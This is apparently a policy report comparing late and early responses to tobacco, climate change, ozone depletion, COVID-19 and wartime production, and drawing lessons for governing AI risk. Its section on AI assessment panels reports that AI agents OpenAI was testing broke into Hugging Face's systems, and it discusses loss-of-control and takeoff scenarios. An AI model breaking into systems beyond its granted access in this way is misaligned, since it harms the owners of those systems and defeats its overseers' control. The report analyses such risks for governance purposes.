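ExxonMobil denies hiding what it knew. It responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 ruling by a New York judge, who cleared it of misleading investors about the cost of future climate rules and praised its employees' diligence. But that case was about accounting, and the judge said the ruling did not absolve the company of responsibility for climate change. ExxonMobil has also complained that critics mix Exxon's research with advertisements by Mobil, a separate company until 1999. That objection is fair for some older comparisons, but the public statements in the table all date from after the merger.

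American courts have not settled whether local governments can sue over the alleged deception. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor to pay for local damage from climate change. The companies argue that federal law overrides the state laws Boulder relies on (Drugmand, 2026, *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court*). The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026, and the Trump administration urged it to end the suit. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). After the hearing, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. The court had not ruled by late November.

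The justices are deciding whether such cases can go ahead, not whether the companies deceived anyone. If the cases go ahead, the companies may have to hand over more internal documents. Much of what historians know about the tobacco campaign comes from papers that tobacco companies had to release because of earlier lawsuits.

### When the industry gives the warning

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who run the industry. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No tobacco executive of the 1950s said anything comparable about cigarettes. These warnings make it harder for the same companies to claim later that the danger is imaginary. They also help persuade people that the danger is real, which is mainly what tobacco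 and oil companies campaigned to prevent.

Sceptics can dismiss AI companies' warnings about their own products as advertising, since a product powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds like a good investment. Experts also disagree honestly about the danger. Scientists had established that smoking causes cancer, but they have not established how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so someone who doubts the danger is not necessarily manufacturing doubt. This uncertainty also makes it easier for a company to ask for more evidence before it accepts any rules.

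A company can warn about a danger and still lobby against rules to reduce it. OpenAI, for example, opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. A company may sincerely want regulation but object to a badly written law, or to one that its competitors could escape. Or it may support regulation in general because that commits it to nothing, and then oppose each bill that might pass.

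Oil companies have been suspected of supporting climate policies that they expect to fail. ExxonMobil had said for years that it supported a carbon tax. In 2021, Greenpeace secretly recorded one of the company's lobbyists saying that no such tax would ever pass and that supporting one gave ExxonMobil a talking point. ExxonMobil said that the lobbyist did not speak for the company.

Even support for a specific law can be self-interested. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Its rivals complained that the law's advertising restrictions would protect Philip Morris's Marlboro, already the best-selling brand. The law still gave regulators powers they had sought for years. An AI company's support for a bill is most convincing when the bill would slow its own work as much as its competitors'.

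## Does action depend on an official scientific assessment?

Official scientific assessments have helped, but governments have acted on several warnings before any official body had settled the facts, and more than three decades of agreed climate reports have not led to adequate emissions cuts. The assessments come from standing groups of experts that report to governments on what scientists know. They can counter manufactured doubt, which works by making the facts look unsettled. The ozone panels were especially useful because they also assessed what could replace the harmful chemicals.

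### How the IPCC works

The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They use a fixed vocabulary to show how certain each finding is. The IPCC (2024) calls its reports "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", so authors can explain what a carbon tax would do but cannot tell governments to adopt one.

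Each main report goes through four stages.

1. Authors write a first draft, and any interested expert can comment on it.
2. They write a second draft and a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
3. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
4. Governments meet the authors and agree on the summary line by line. They then accept the full report without going through its wording.

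IPCC authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts. The IPCC counted 206,478 comments across all stages of its last complete set of reports.

In the unusual line-by-line approval, any government can object to a sentence, but the authors attend to ensure that changes still match the underlying chapters. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) argues that the process gives governments a sense of ownership of the findings. A minister cannot easily dismiss a summary that the ministry's own delegates approved.

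The drawback is that governments can remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they removed figures showing emissions by countries' income level from one summary. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also deleted most of the summary's text on that chapter. The full chapters were unchanged, but far fewer people read them than read the summary.

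Governments can also hold up the reports. For nearly three years they have disagreed about when to publish the next set. Some want all three main reports in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others say this would leave authors less than three years and would fit the science to a political timetable, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). In early December 2026 governments agreed on a 2027 budget but again put off a decision on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

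### Panels that looked for substitutes

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years based on the latest evidence. Three panels provide this evidence in reports. One covers the atmosphere, another covers the effects of ultraviolet light on people and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes and their cost. Governments do not negotiate the wording of these reports.

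The technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, and it works through committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration and foam. Governments ask it narrow questions, such as whether hospitals can do without a given gas, and by when, or how much money poorer countries will need over the next three years. In 1989 its predecessor reported that industry could give up nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000. A year later, in London, governments adopted 2000 as the deadline.

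In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson argued that assessments mattered more to the ozone treaty than individual discoveries did. Until the mid-1980s, several national bodies published competing assessments, and each side could quote the one that supported its position. The 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization involved about 150 scientists from several countries, and neither side could easily dismiss it. Specialists already knew much of what it contained, but it led negotiators to stop arguing about whether continued growth in CFCs was dangerous and start arguing about how far to cut them.

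Parson gave the technology panels much of the credit for what followed. Outsiders struggle to contradict a company that claims it cannot do without a chemical, but its competitors' engineers can tell whether the claim is true. These engineers had a reason to take part because they learned about new methods early. The panels kept finding that industry could cut back faster than the treaty required, so governments tightened the treaty, which gave companies a reason to look for more substitutes.

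The IPCC also assesses ways of cutting emissions, but its assessments rely mostly on published research, cover the whole world economy, and come several years apart. The ozone panels would be hard to copy for climate change because CFCs had a limited number of uses, while almost everything people do uses energy.

### Haas's epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas attributed the ozone treaty to the influence of people rather than reports. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Politicians turn to these experts when they face a problem they do not understand. The experts gain lasting influence when they take posts in ministries and international organisations.

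Haas first studied the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, where governments that gave marine scientists a role tended to adopt stronger measures. In the ozone case, he pointed to atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in the American government and the UN Environment Programme, who knew one another and pressed for the same controls. This helps explain why the United States led while Britain, where the government listened to ICI, held back.

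Karen Litfin disputed this account in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She found that scientists who accepted the same evidence often disagreed about what governments should do, and that officials who selected and framed the evidence had more influence than the scientists.

Climate scientists are also a problem for Haas's theory. They share a diagnosis, they have had access to governments since the 1980s, and most want emissions cut. Haas later replied that governments had controlled the IPCC too tightly for its experts to gain the influence he had described. He may be right, but governments keep the tightest control when a lot of money is at stake, so the cost of acting may explain both the panel's weakness and the weak policy.

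### Which came first?

Societies have often acted before a trusted body had settled the facts, or when it had settled only part of the question.

| Action | What official assessments had established |
|---|---|
| US limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | No agreement that ordinary exposure harmed children |
| US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | A 1976 academy report supported the theory, but nobody had measured any loss of ozone |
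| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The 1986 review forecast gradual loss, but the cause of the ozone hole was unknown |
| US acid rain law, 1990 | The government's ten-year assessment was not finished |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Five sets of IPCC reports had established the cause and the danger |

The 1976 academy report advised waiting up to two years before regulating aerosol sprays, but federal agencies announced within weeks that they would restrict them, and Oregon had already passed a ban. On acid rain, the government spent about half a billion dollars on its research programme, NAPAP, but the final report came too late to have much effect on the 1990 law. By then Congress had enough evidence that sulphur was doing damage, and a way to cut it that power companies could afford.

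The Ozone Trends Panel of 1988 is a clearer example of what an assessment can add. After it concluded that CFCs caused the ozone hole, DuPont and then governments moved from limiting the chemicals to phasing them out. The panel reported six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so its findings cannot explain why they signed.

Full agreement was therefore not necessary, though in most of these cases somebody with authority had said the danger was plausible. Agreement was not sufficient either, since every member of the IPCC receives the same reports, yet some have cut emissions by more than a third since 1990 and others have raised them. These differences must have other causes, mainly how much it costs to cut emissions and who pays. Agreement seems to help, especially when the response is affordable. Five cases are too few to prove this, and nobody knows how much weaker climate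 policy would have been without the IPCC.

### Does it help to tell the public?

An assessment might also work by persuading voters. Sander van der Linden and colleagues call the public's estimate of scientific agreement a "gateway belief". They propose that people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet become more convinced of it themselves, then more worried, and then more willing to support action.

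In a 2015 experiment with about 1,100 Americans, telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of that agreement by about 13 percentage points. A repeat with 6,301 people, published in 2019, found a rise of about 16 points but much smaller changes in worry and support for action.

The largest international test, published by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues in 2024, covered 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some read a message saying that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and others did not. The researchers measured the difference between the groups' answers in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

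| Outcome | Effect of the message | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a more accurate estimate than about 68 percent of those who did not. The average reader also supported action more strongly than about 51 percent of non-readers, compared with the 50 percent expected if the message had no effect. Adding to the message that 88 percent of scientists regard climate change as a crisis made no difference.

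Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, had predicted something like this. He reanalysed the 2015 data and objected that the message had changed what people said about scientists but had not made them noticeably more supportive of climate policy than the control group. He also argued that people judge experts by whether the experts agree with their own side. In a 2011 experiment he ran with two colleagues, participants tended to accept a fictional scientist as an expert when the scientist took the view common in their cultural group. Americans had also been hearing about the consensus for years and were as divided as before.

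Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the message works indirectly, through a chain of small changes that a direct comparison can miss. In the 27-country test, the message worked better on right-leaning people and on those who distrusted climate scientists, which is not what one would expect from Kahan's account of group loyalty. But he was right that it barely changed support for policy. However, reading a short text once is a weak test of what decades of reports might do, and the IPCC writes mainly for officials.

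### When the official body was wrong

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. So health authorities told people to wash their hands, clean surfaces and keep their distance, and said little about ventilation.

There was already evidence against this. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, had rehearsed together for two and a half hours, one of them with symptoms. In all, 53 fell ill and two died, which is hard to explain by droplets and shared surfaces alone. In July the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. A few days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.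 It accepted inhalation as a main route only in spring 2021, and used the word "airborne" in its public advice that December.

The WHO's advisers came mostly from infection control in hospitals, where the droplet theory had been standard for decades. Many believed that only particles smaller than five thousandths of a millimetre could float, although much larger ones can. They asked for strong proof before changing the advice, but had not asked for similar proof that the virus was not airborne. Recognising airborne spread would also have meant recommending better masks, which were scarce. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in 2022 that she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier.

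Japan acted without waiting for an official scientific assessment. In March 2020 its experts were already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, because they had noticed where infections clustered. Nobody has a good estimate of how many lives the same advice would have saved elsewhere, but precautions such as opening a window take little effort.

Official bodies tend to err towards caution because they issue findings only when most of their members agree. The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not yet model it. A government that acts only on official assessments will respond late to any risk that is slow to appear in them.

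### Two panels for AI

Two international assessments of AI already exist, and both began while experts still disagreed about how serious the danger was. One is the International AI Safety Report, which countries commissioned at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. More than 30 countries, including the United States and China, mandated the first full edition of January 2025, according to the UK government.

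The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the second edition of a yearly assessment of general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content, according to the report. It makes no policy recommendations. Because a yearly report dates quickly, the experts also publish shorter updates. One update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

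The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

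In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also respond to events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the panel had published a brief on the case, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that three risk factors had come together outside a laboratory: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. By November it had published a second brief,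 on what countries need to benefit from AI. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

Neither body needs governments to approve its text, so both are much faster than the IPCC. They are also easier to ignore, because no government has endorsed their findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. He cites climate change as proof that the right balance can spur governments to act. The climate record supports only a weaker claim, because the IPCC has had a good deal of both credibility and legitimacy.

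### What AI experts still dispute

The largest disagreement is about losing control of AI. According to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, some experts thought this implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach warns against treating the uncertainty as reassurance, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

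The panel also cannot yet say with confidence whether the time AI saves on particular tasks will make whole economies grow faster, or how AI will affect jobs overall. AI is making it easier to engineer dangerous organisms, but how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic is poorly understood. There is little evidence about which AI rules are effective.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which could make it harder to hold them responsible.

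AI has no equivalent of the ozone technology panel, in which engineers from rival companies tell governments which precautions are feasible and by what date. Such a panel could check a developer's claim that a safeguard is impractical. It would help less with the hardest problem, keeping control of highly autonomous systems, because the UN panel reports that nobody yet has reliable methods for doing so. The ozone engineers, by contrast, had to replace a known list of chemicals, and for many uses something nearly as good was already on the market.

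## Can a late but fast response make up for lost time?

A fast response can make up for some lost time. In 2020 people and governments reacted to COVID-19 more strongly than many forecasters had expected, and scientists produced a vaccine in under a year. But waiting an extra week in March 2020 probably caused more than 10,000 additional deaths in England alone, and the fastest parts of the response relied on work done years earlier. Governments have kept some of what they built during the pandemic, though funding and political support have weakened.

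### Martin's thermostat

In a 2020 essay, Sammy Martin, who writes about AI risk, asked why so many early forecasts of the pandemic had been too pessimistic. Martin agreed with critics such as Krakovna that governments had planned badly and reacted slowly. But many people who foresaw the slow start wrongly expected the reaction to stay weak.

In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson doubted that governments could suppress the virus by copying only parts of China's policy. Within two months countries from New Zealand to Germany had suppressed it that way. Behavioural scientists advising the British government doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected. On 1 March the cryptographer Wei Dai predicted 190 to 760 million deaths, with half the world infected. In *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*,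 Cullinan (2026) gives the official toll as about 7 million and the estimated excess deaths as 28 million.

Some of that error was unrelated to people's behavior. Early data suggested that 10 to 20 percent of infected people would need hospital treatment, but Martin later put the British figure at about 2.3 percent. Dai's guess about infections was fairly close, since one study estimated that 44 percent of the world had caught the virus by November 2021. Forecasters had not foreseen how long people would delay infection, in many cases until after they were vaccinated.

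Martin called the strong late reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel. The phrase means "we who are about to die don't want to". Stefan Schubert, who commented on the essay, had already named the corresponding forecasting error "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming.

The effect shows up in the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, 100 people infect 200, who infect 400. If R is 0.5, 100 people infect 50, who infect 25. When R is 1, new infections stay level. Knock, Whittles and colleagues estimated that R in England was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic (*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, 2021). Martin argued that people's reactions then push R towards 1,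 much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room.

1. Infections rise, and hospital admissions and deaths follow a few weeks later.
2. People read the news and stay at home, and governments impose restrictions. R falls below 1.
3. Infections fall, and after another delay the news improves.
4. People go out again and governments lift restrictions. R rises above 1, and the cycle repeats.

Because news of infections arrives late, R swings above and below 1 instead of settling there. In England, R was 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown, above 1 in every region by mid-August, and 0.88 in the middle of the second lockdown in November.

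This thermostat limits growth but does not bring deaths down to an acceptable level. If R returns to 1 when 1,000 people are dying each day, deaths continue at that rate and total 365,000 in a year. The United States recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Martin thought governments could do better than the thermostat with even a little planning, and pointed to Wuhan, where R fell to 0.4.

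### Where the thermostat fails

Martin cautioned that this effect cannot replace planning, because people react strongly only while a danger is close and they have reliable news about it. Martin added that the effect may be stronger for diseases, which people have always feared, than for a danger that has never occurred before.

The reaction also has a maximum strength. England's first lockdown cut R by about three quarters. The same cut would have reduced an R of 2 to about 0.5 and ended the epidemic quickly, even after a late start. But it would have reduced an R of 8 only to about 1.9, and infections would have kept growing. So whether a late reaction was enough depended partly on how transmissible the virus happened to be.

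Cullinan describes a study of 20 countries that found many people could not respond because they could not afford to stop working or had no room to isolate at home. In countries such as Ethiopia and Mozambique, where lockdowns stopped informal work, some households went hungry within days.

One reader of the essay pointed out that people who stayed at home were protecting themselves as well as others. That gave them a selfish reason to act, which is missing when free-riding is the problem.

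Martin also sketched how the effect might work in a slow AI takeoff. Warning signs worsen over a couple of years, most people ignore the experts and the smaller disasters, and then governments suddenly ban or restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or when it is too late. Another reader doubted that such late bans would help for long, because developers would keep finding ways to build more capable AI without more computing power.

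### The price of a week

When infections double every three days, they multiply about fivefold in a week. European epidemics grew at close to that rate, according to *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe*, and a typical one expanded more than tenfold in the time its government took to impose a lockdown.

Cases also grow much faster than they fall. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21 percent a day before any measures took effect, enough to nearly quadruple in a week. Under lockdown, cases fell by only about 4 percent a day, so undoing one week of growth took almost five weeks. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier would have shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

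The two studies also estimated how many people would have died in England's first wave if the government had acted at a different time.

| Timing of measures | Deaths by 1 July (Knock and colleagues) | Deaths by 1 June (Arnold and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks earlier | no estimate | 3,100 |
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 12,000 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | 46,400 |
| One week later | 132,800 | no estimate |

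Knock and colleagues estimated that 15,900 to 38,400 people would have died if lockdown had started one week earlier, which implies roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths than in the actual first wave. They warned that because fewer people would then have been immune, the second wave could have been larger unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry used the Knock estimate in its second report, published in November 2025. In a statement on the report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett called the British response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". Ministers knew that the virus would infect up to 80 percent of the population in a reasonable worst case, and they learned that the country could not test and trace on the scale of a pandemic. Yet they waited until 16 March to advise people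 to avoid social contact, and until 23 March to order a lockdown.

Hallett accepted that by then the government had no choice but to lock down, but blamed its earlier delay for this. If it had introduced milder measures sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

The UK's governments were late again in autumn 2020. She judged these delays more harshly, because ministers by then had better data, more tests and months of warning. England did not impose a short lockdown in September or early October, and then had to impose a longer one on 5 November. In December the governments of all four UK nations kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas while the more infectious Alpha variant spread.

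### The dispute over 23,000 lives

The inquiry said in the executive summary of its report that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 percent, or about 23,000. Humpherson (2026), writing for Britain's statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected that this overstated the figure's certainty. He also found that the modellers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures forward by a week, so the 23,000 was not the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

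In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that the word "established" was too definitive, but said the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier was based on all the evidence and still stood.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two academics critical of lockdowns, argued that nobody can test the model's assumptions and that many people had cut down on travel before 23 March (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They also said that the modelling had not appeared in a scientific journal, but *Science Translational Medicine* published it in 2021.

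The statistician Simon Wood raised a more serious challenge. People who died of COVID-19 typically did so about three weeks after catching it, so he used daily deaths to estimate when they had been infected. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020), he concluded that fatal infections in the UK were probably already falling before the lockdown began, and that they started to fall only a day or two later in Sweden, which never had a full lockdown.

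Later evidence gave Wood some support. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and the answers also suggest an early peak. The paper adds that governments impose lockdowns only while cases are rising and that every wave eventually falls, so a fall after a lockdown does not prove that the lockdown caused it. But Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases kept growing by about 6 percent a day until early April, when they would expect a lockdown to start affecting the figures.

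If Wood is right, the lockdown itself saved fewer lives than the inquiry believed, but starting earlier would still have saved many. In that case, voluntary caution and the milder measures started the fall in infections, and the Knock estimate assumes those measures also began earlier. It remains uncertain whether people would have been as cautious a week earlier, when there was less bad news to frighten them.

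Wood and colleagues also argue that the response was too expensive. They compare a cost of at least £1 trillion with at most 3 million years of life saved, or more than £300,000 per year of life. Britain's health service normally pays up to about £30,000 for a treatment that saves one year of life. Some of the £1 trillion would have been lost anyway, because frightened people spend less. The high cost is also a reason to act early, since a smaller epidemic needs shorter restrictions.

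### Eleven months to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later, and was the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine after full trials. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the genome, thanks to earlier research on mRNA and coronaviruses. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. Developers saved time by overlapping trial stages that they usually run one after another. Governments ordered doses and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and regulators examined results as they came in. Money could speed up all of this, but not the wait to see whether vaccinated volunteers fell ill less often.

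The vaccines saved an estimated 450,000 lives in England, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*. Two estimates for the whole world differ widely, though both are in the millions. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues arrived at a lower figure, about 2.5 million up to October 2024, partly because they assumed that the virus was less deadly. The higher estimate assumes that people without vaccines would not have taken extra precautions as deaths rose, which is unlikely if Martin is right about the thermostat.

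Doctors also found a useful treatment quickly. A British trial showed in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap and widely available steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. The drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*.

Despite this speed, vaccination had barely begun by the end of 2020, when official counts had already recorded about 1.8 million COVID-19 deaths. In low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people had received a dose even by the end of 2021.

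### American factories, 1940 to 1944

The best-known case of a late but fast response is American war production in the Second World War. In May 1940, as German troops advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories had built fewer than 3,000 military aircraft in 1939. They passed 50,000 a year in 1943 and built about 96,000 in 1944. Shipyards took around 230 days to build each of the first Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, and later averaged about 42 days.

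Washington achieved this by raising military spending from about 2 percent of national output in 1940 to more than a third in 1944. The government paid for most of the new war factories, as it later did for some vaccine plants, so firms did not have to risk their own money on how long the war would last. In February 1942 carmakers stopped building civilian cars and switched their plants to making weapons.

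The effort began well before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. British and French orders had been expanding American aircraft factories since 1938. Congress approved a huge increase in the navy in July 1940, and the aircraft carriers that joined the Pacific war in 1943 were ordered around that time. The B-17 bomber had first flown in 1935. The Depression had left millions of workers and many factories idle, so the country could produce far more weapons without first giving up much else.

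The delay still led to heavy losses. In the first eight months of 1942, German submarines sank about 600 ships, many of them close to the American coast, where the navy had too few escorts. But the United States had oceans on either side, and Britain, the Soviet Union and China were already fighting its enemies. French aircraft production was also rising steeply when Germany invaded in May 1940, but France had no such protection and signed an armistice six weeks later.

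In the pandemic, lockdowns and voluntary caution slowed the virus until vaccines arrived, and in the war, allied armies gave American factories time to expand. Some dangers allow no late response, and stories about successful late efforts tend to come from the countries that survived long enough to finish them.

### What governments kept

The World Health Assembly, made up of the WHO's members, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

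Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from this material. Poorer countries fear that they will hand over samples and then wait for vaccines again, while countries with large drug industries are wary of what their companies would have to give away. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. They now aim to finish in time for the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the first cases in Wuhan.

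The United States has taken no part in this. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the country left a year later. It had been the WHO's largest donor, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In August 2025 the American health department announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA technology was behind two of the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines.

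In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. According to the declaration, preparedness is underfunded by an estimated $15 billion a year. Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* that supporters in civil society complained that the declaration contains few measurable commitments or deadlines. They pointed to a fast-growing Ebola outbreak and to H5N1 bird flu, which is still infecting farm animals.

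"Panic, then neglect" describes the funding fairly well, since governments found trillions of dollars during the emergency but have not found $15 billion a year since. But they have not returned to where they started. SARS led to the health regulations of 2005, and Ebola led to CEPI, which later helped fund COVID-19 vaccines. Since COVID-19, countries have strengthened the health regulations, and the World Bank has set up a fund to help poorer countries prepare. Britain held a large national pandemic exercise in 2025, its first since Cygnus. More countries can now make mRNA vaccines.

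Ministers were not alarmed enough in February 2020, so "panic" is also the wrong word for that month. "Neglect" is too mild for American policy since 2025, because the administration has deliberately left or opposed the international arrangements. It also objected to parts of the UN declaration on reproductive health and to the treaties the declaration mentions.

The United States also dismantled much of its war effort after 1945. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years, and it was badly prepared when the Korean War began in 1950. After that, military spending stayed high for decades. The Soviet Union remained a visible threat, and arms companies and their workers had reason to defend the budget every year. Between outbreaks, there is no comparable visible threat to sustain spending on pandemic preparedness, and far fewer voters owe their jobs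 to it.

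## When does waiting for visible harm become too late?

Waiting becomes too late when the time left after the harm becomes visible is shorter than a full response would take. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so a government that waits to see the damage has already committed itself to more damage. Waiting can still be the better choice if people will learn a lot in the meantime and a late remedy would still work. Theorists who have studied this choice disagree mainly about how often those conditions hold.

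### The timing condition

A response takes time at four stages. People have to recognise the danger, governments have to decide what to do, somebody has to carry it out, and the measure has to take effect. Prevention works only if

time to recognise + decide + carry out + take effect < warning period.

For the ozone layer, the four stages took about 26 years, including 16 to recognise the danger and decide on an adequate measure. That was fast enough to prevent severe global ozone loss, which would have developed over most of a century, but far too slow to prevent the ozone hole.

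The length of the recognition stage depends on instruments and on people's willingness to believe the readings, while the length of the decision stage depends on politics. Carrying out the decision takes as long as people need to build or replace equipment. The time it then takes to have an effect depends mostly on natural processes, and money seldom shortens it. For example, a small push needs about ten years to move an asteroid clear of the Earth, however much the spacecraft costs. Some stages can overlap, as they did when governments paid for vaccine factories before the trials had finished.

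In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) argue that a society loses control of whether a bad outcome happens when it needs more time to react than it has left to avoid that outcome. They apply this to tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as the collapse of an ice sheet continues by itself. They estimated that reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best, and thought that the time left to prevent some tipping points might already be close to zero. They acknowledge that some scientists consider a tipping point for the whole planet highly speculative.

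Watching for warning signs may not leave enough time to prevent a collapse. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) modelled a lake whose fish population could collapse because of either angling or building along the shore. The statistical warning signs rose sharply only after the collapse had begun. If angling was the cause, the lake's managers could still save the fish by stopping it at once. If building was the cause, they had to act well before the signs appeared, because they could restore the shoreline only gradually.

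### Why harm continues after the cause is cut

A measure takes longest to take effect when the harm comes from a stock, meaning an amount that has built up over time. The economist Robert Pindyck describes such a stock with one equation (Pindyck, 1998, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*):

dM/dt = βE − δM

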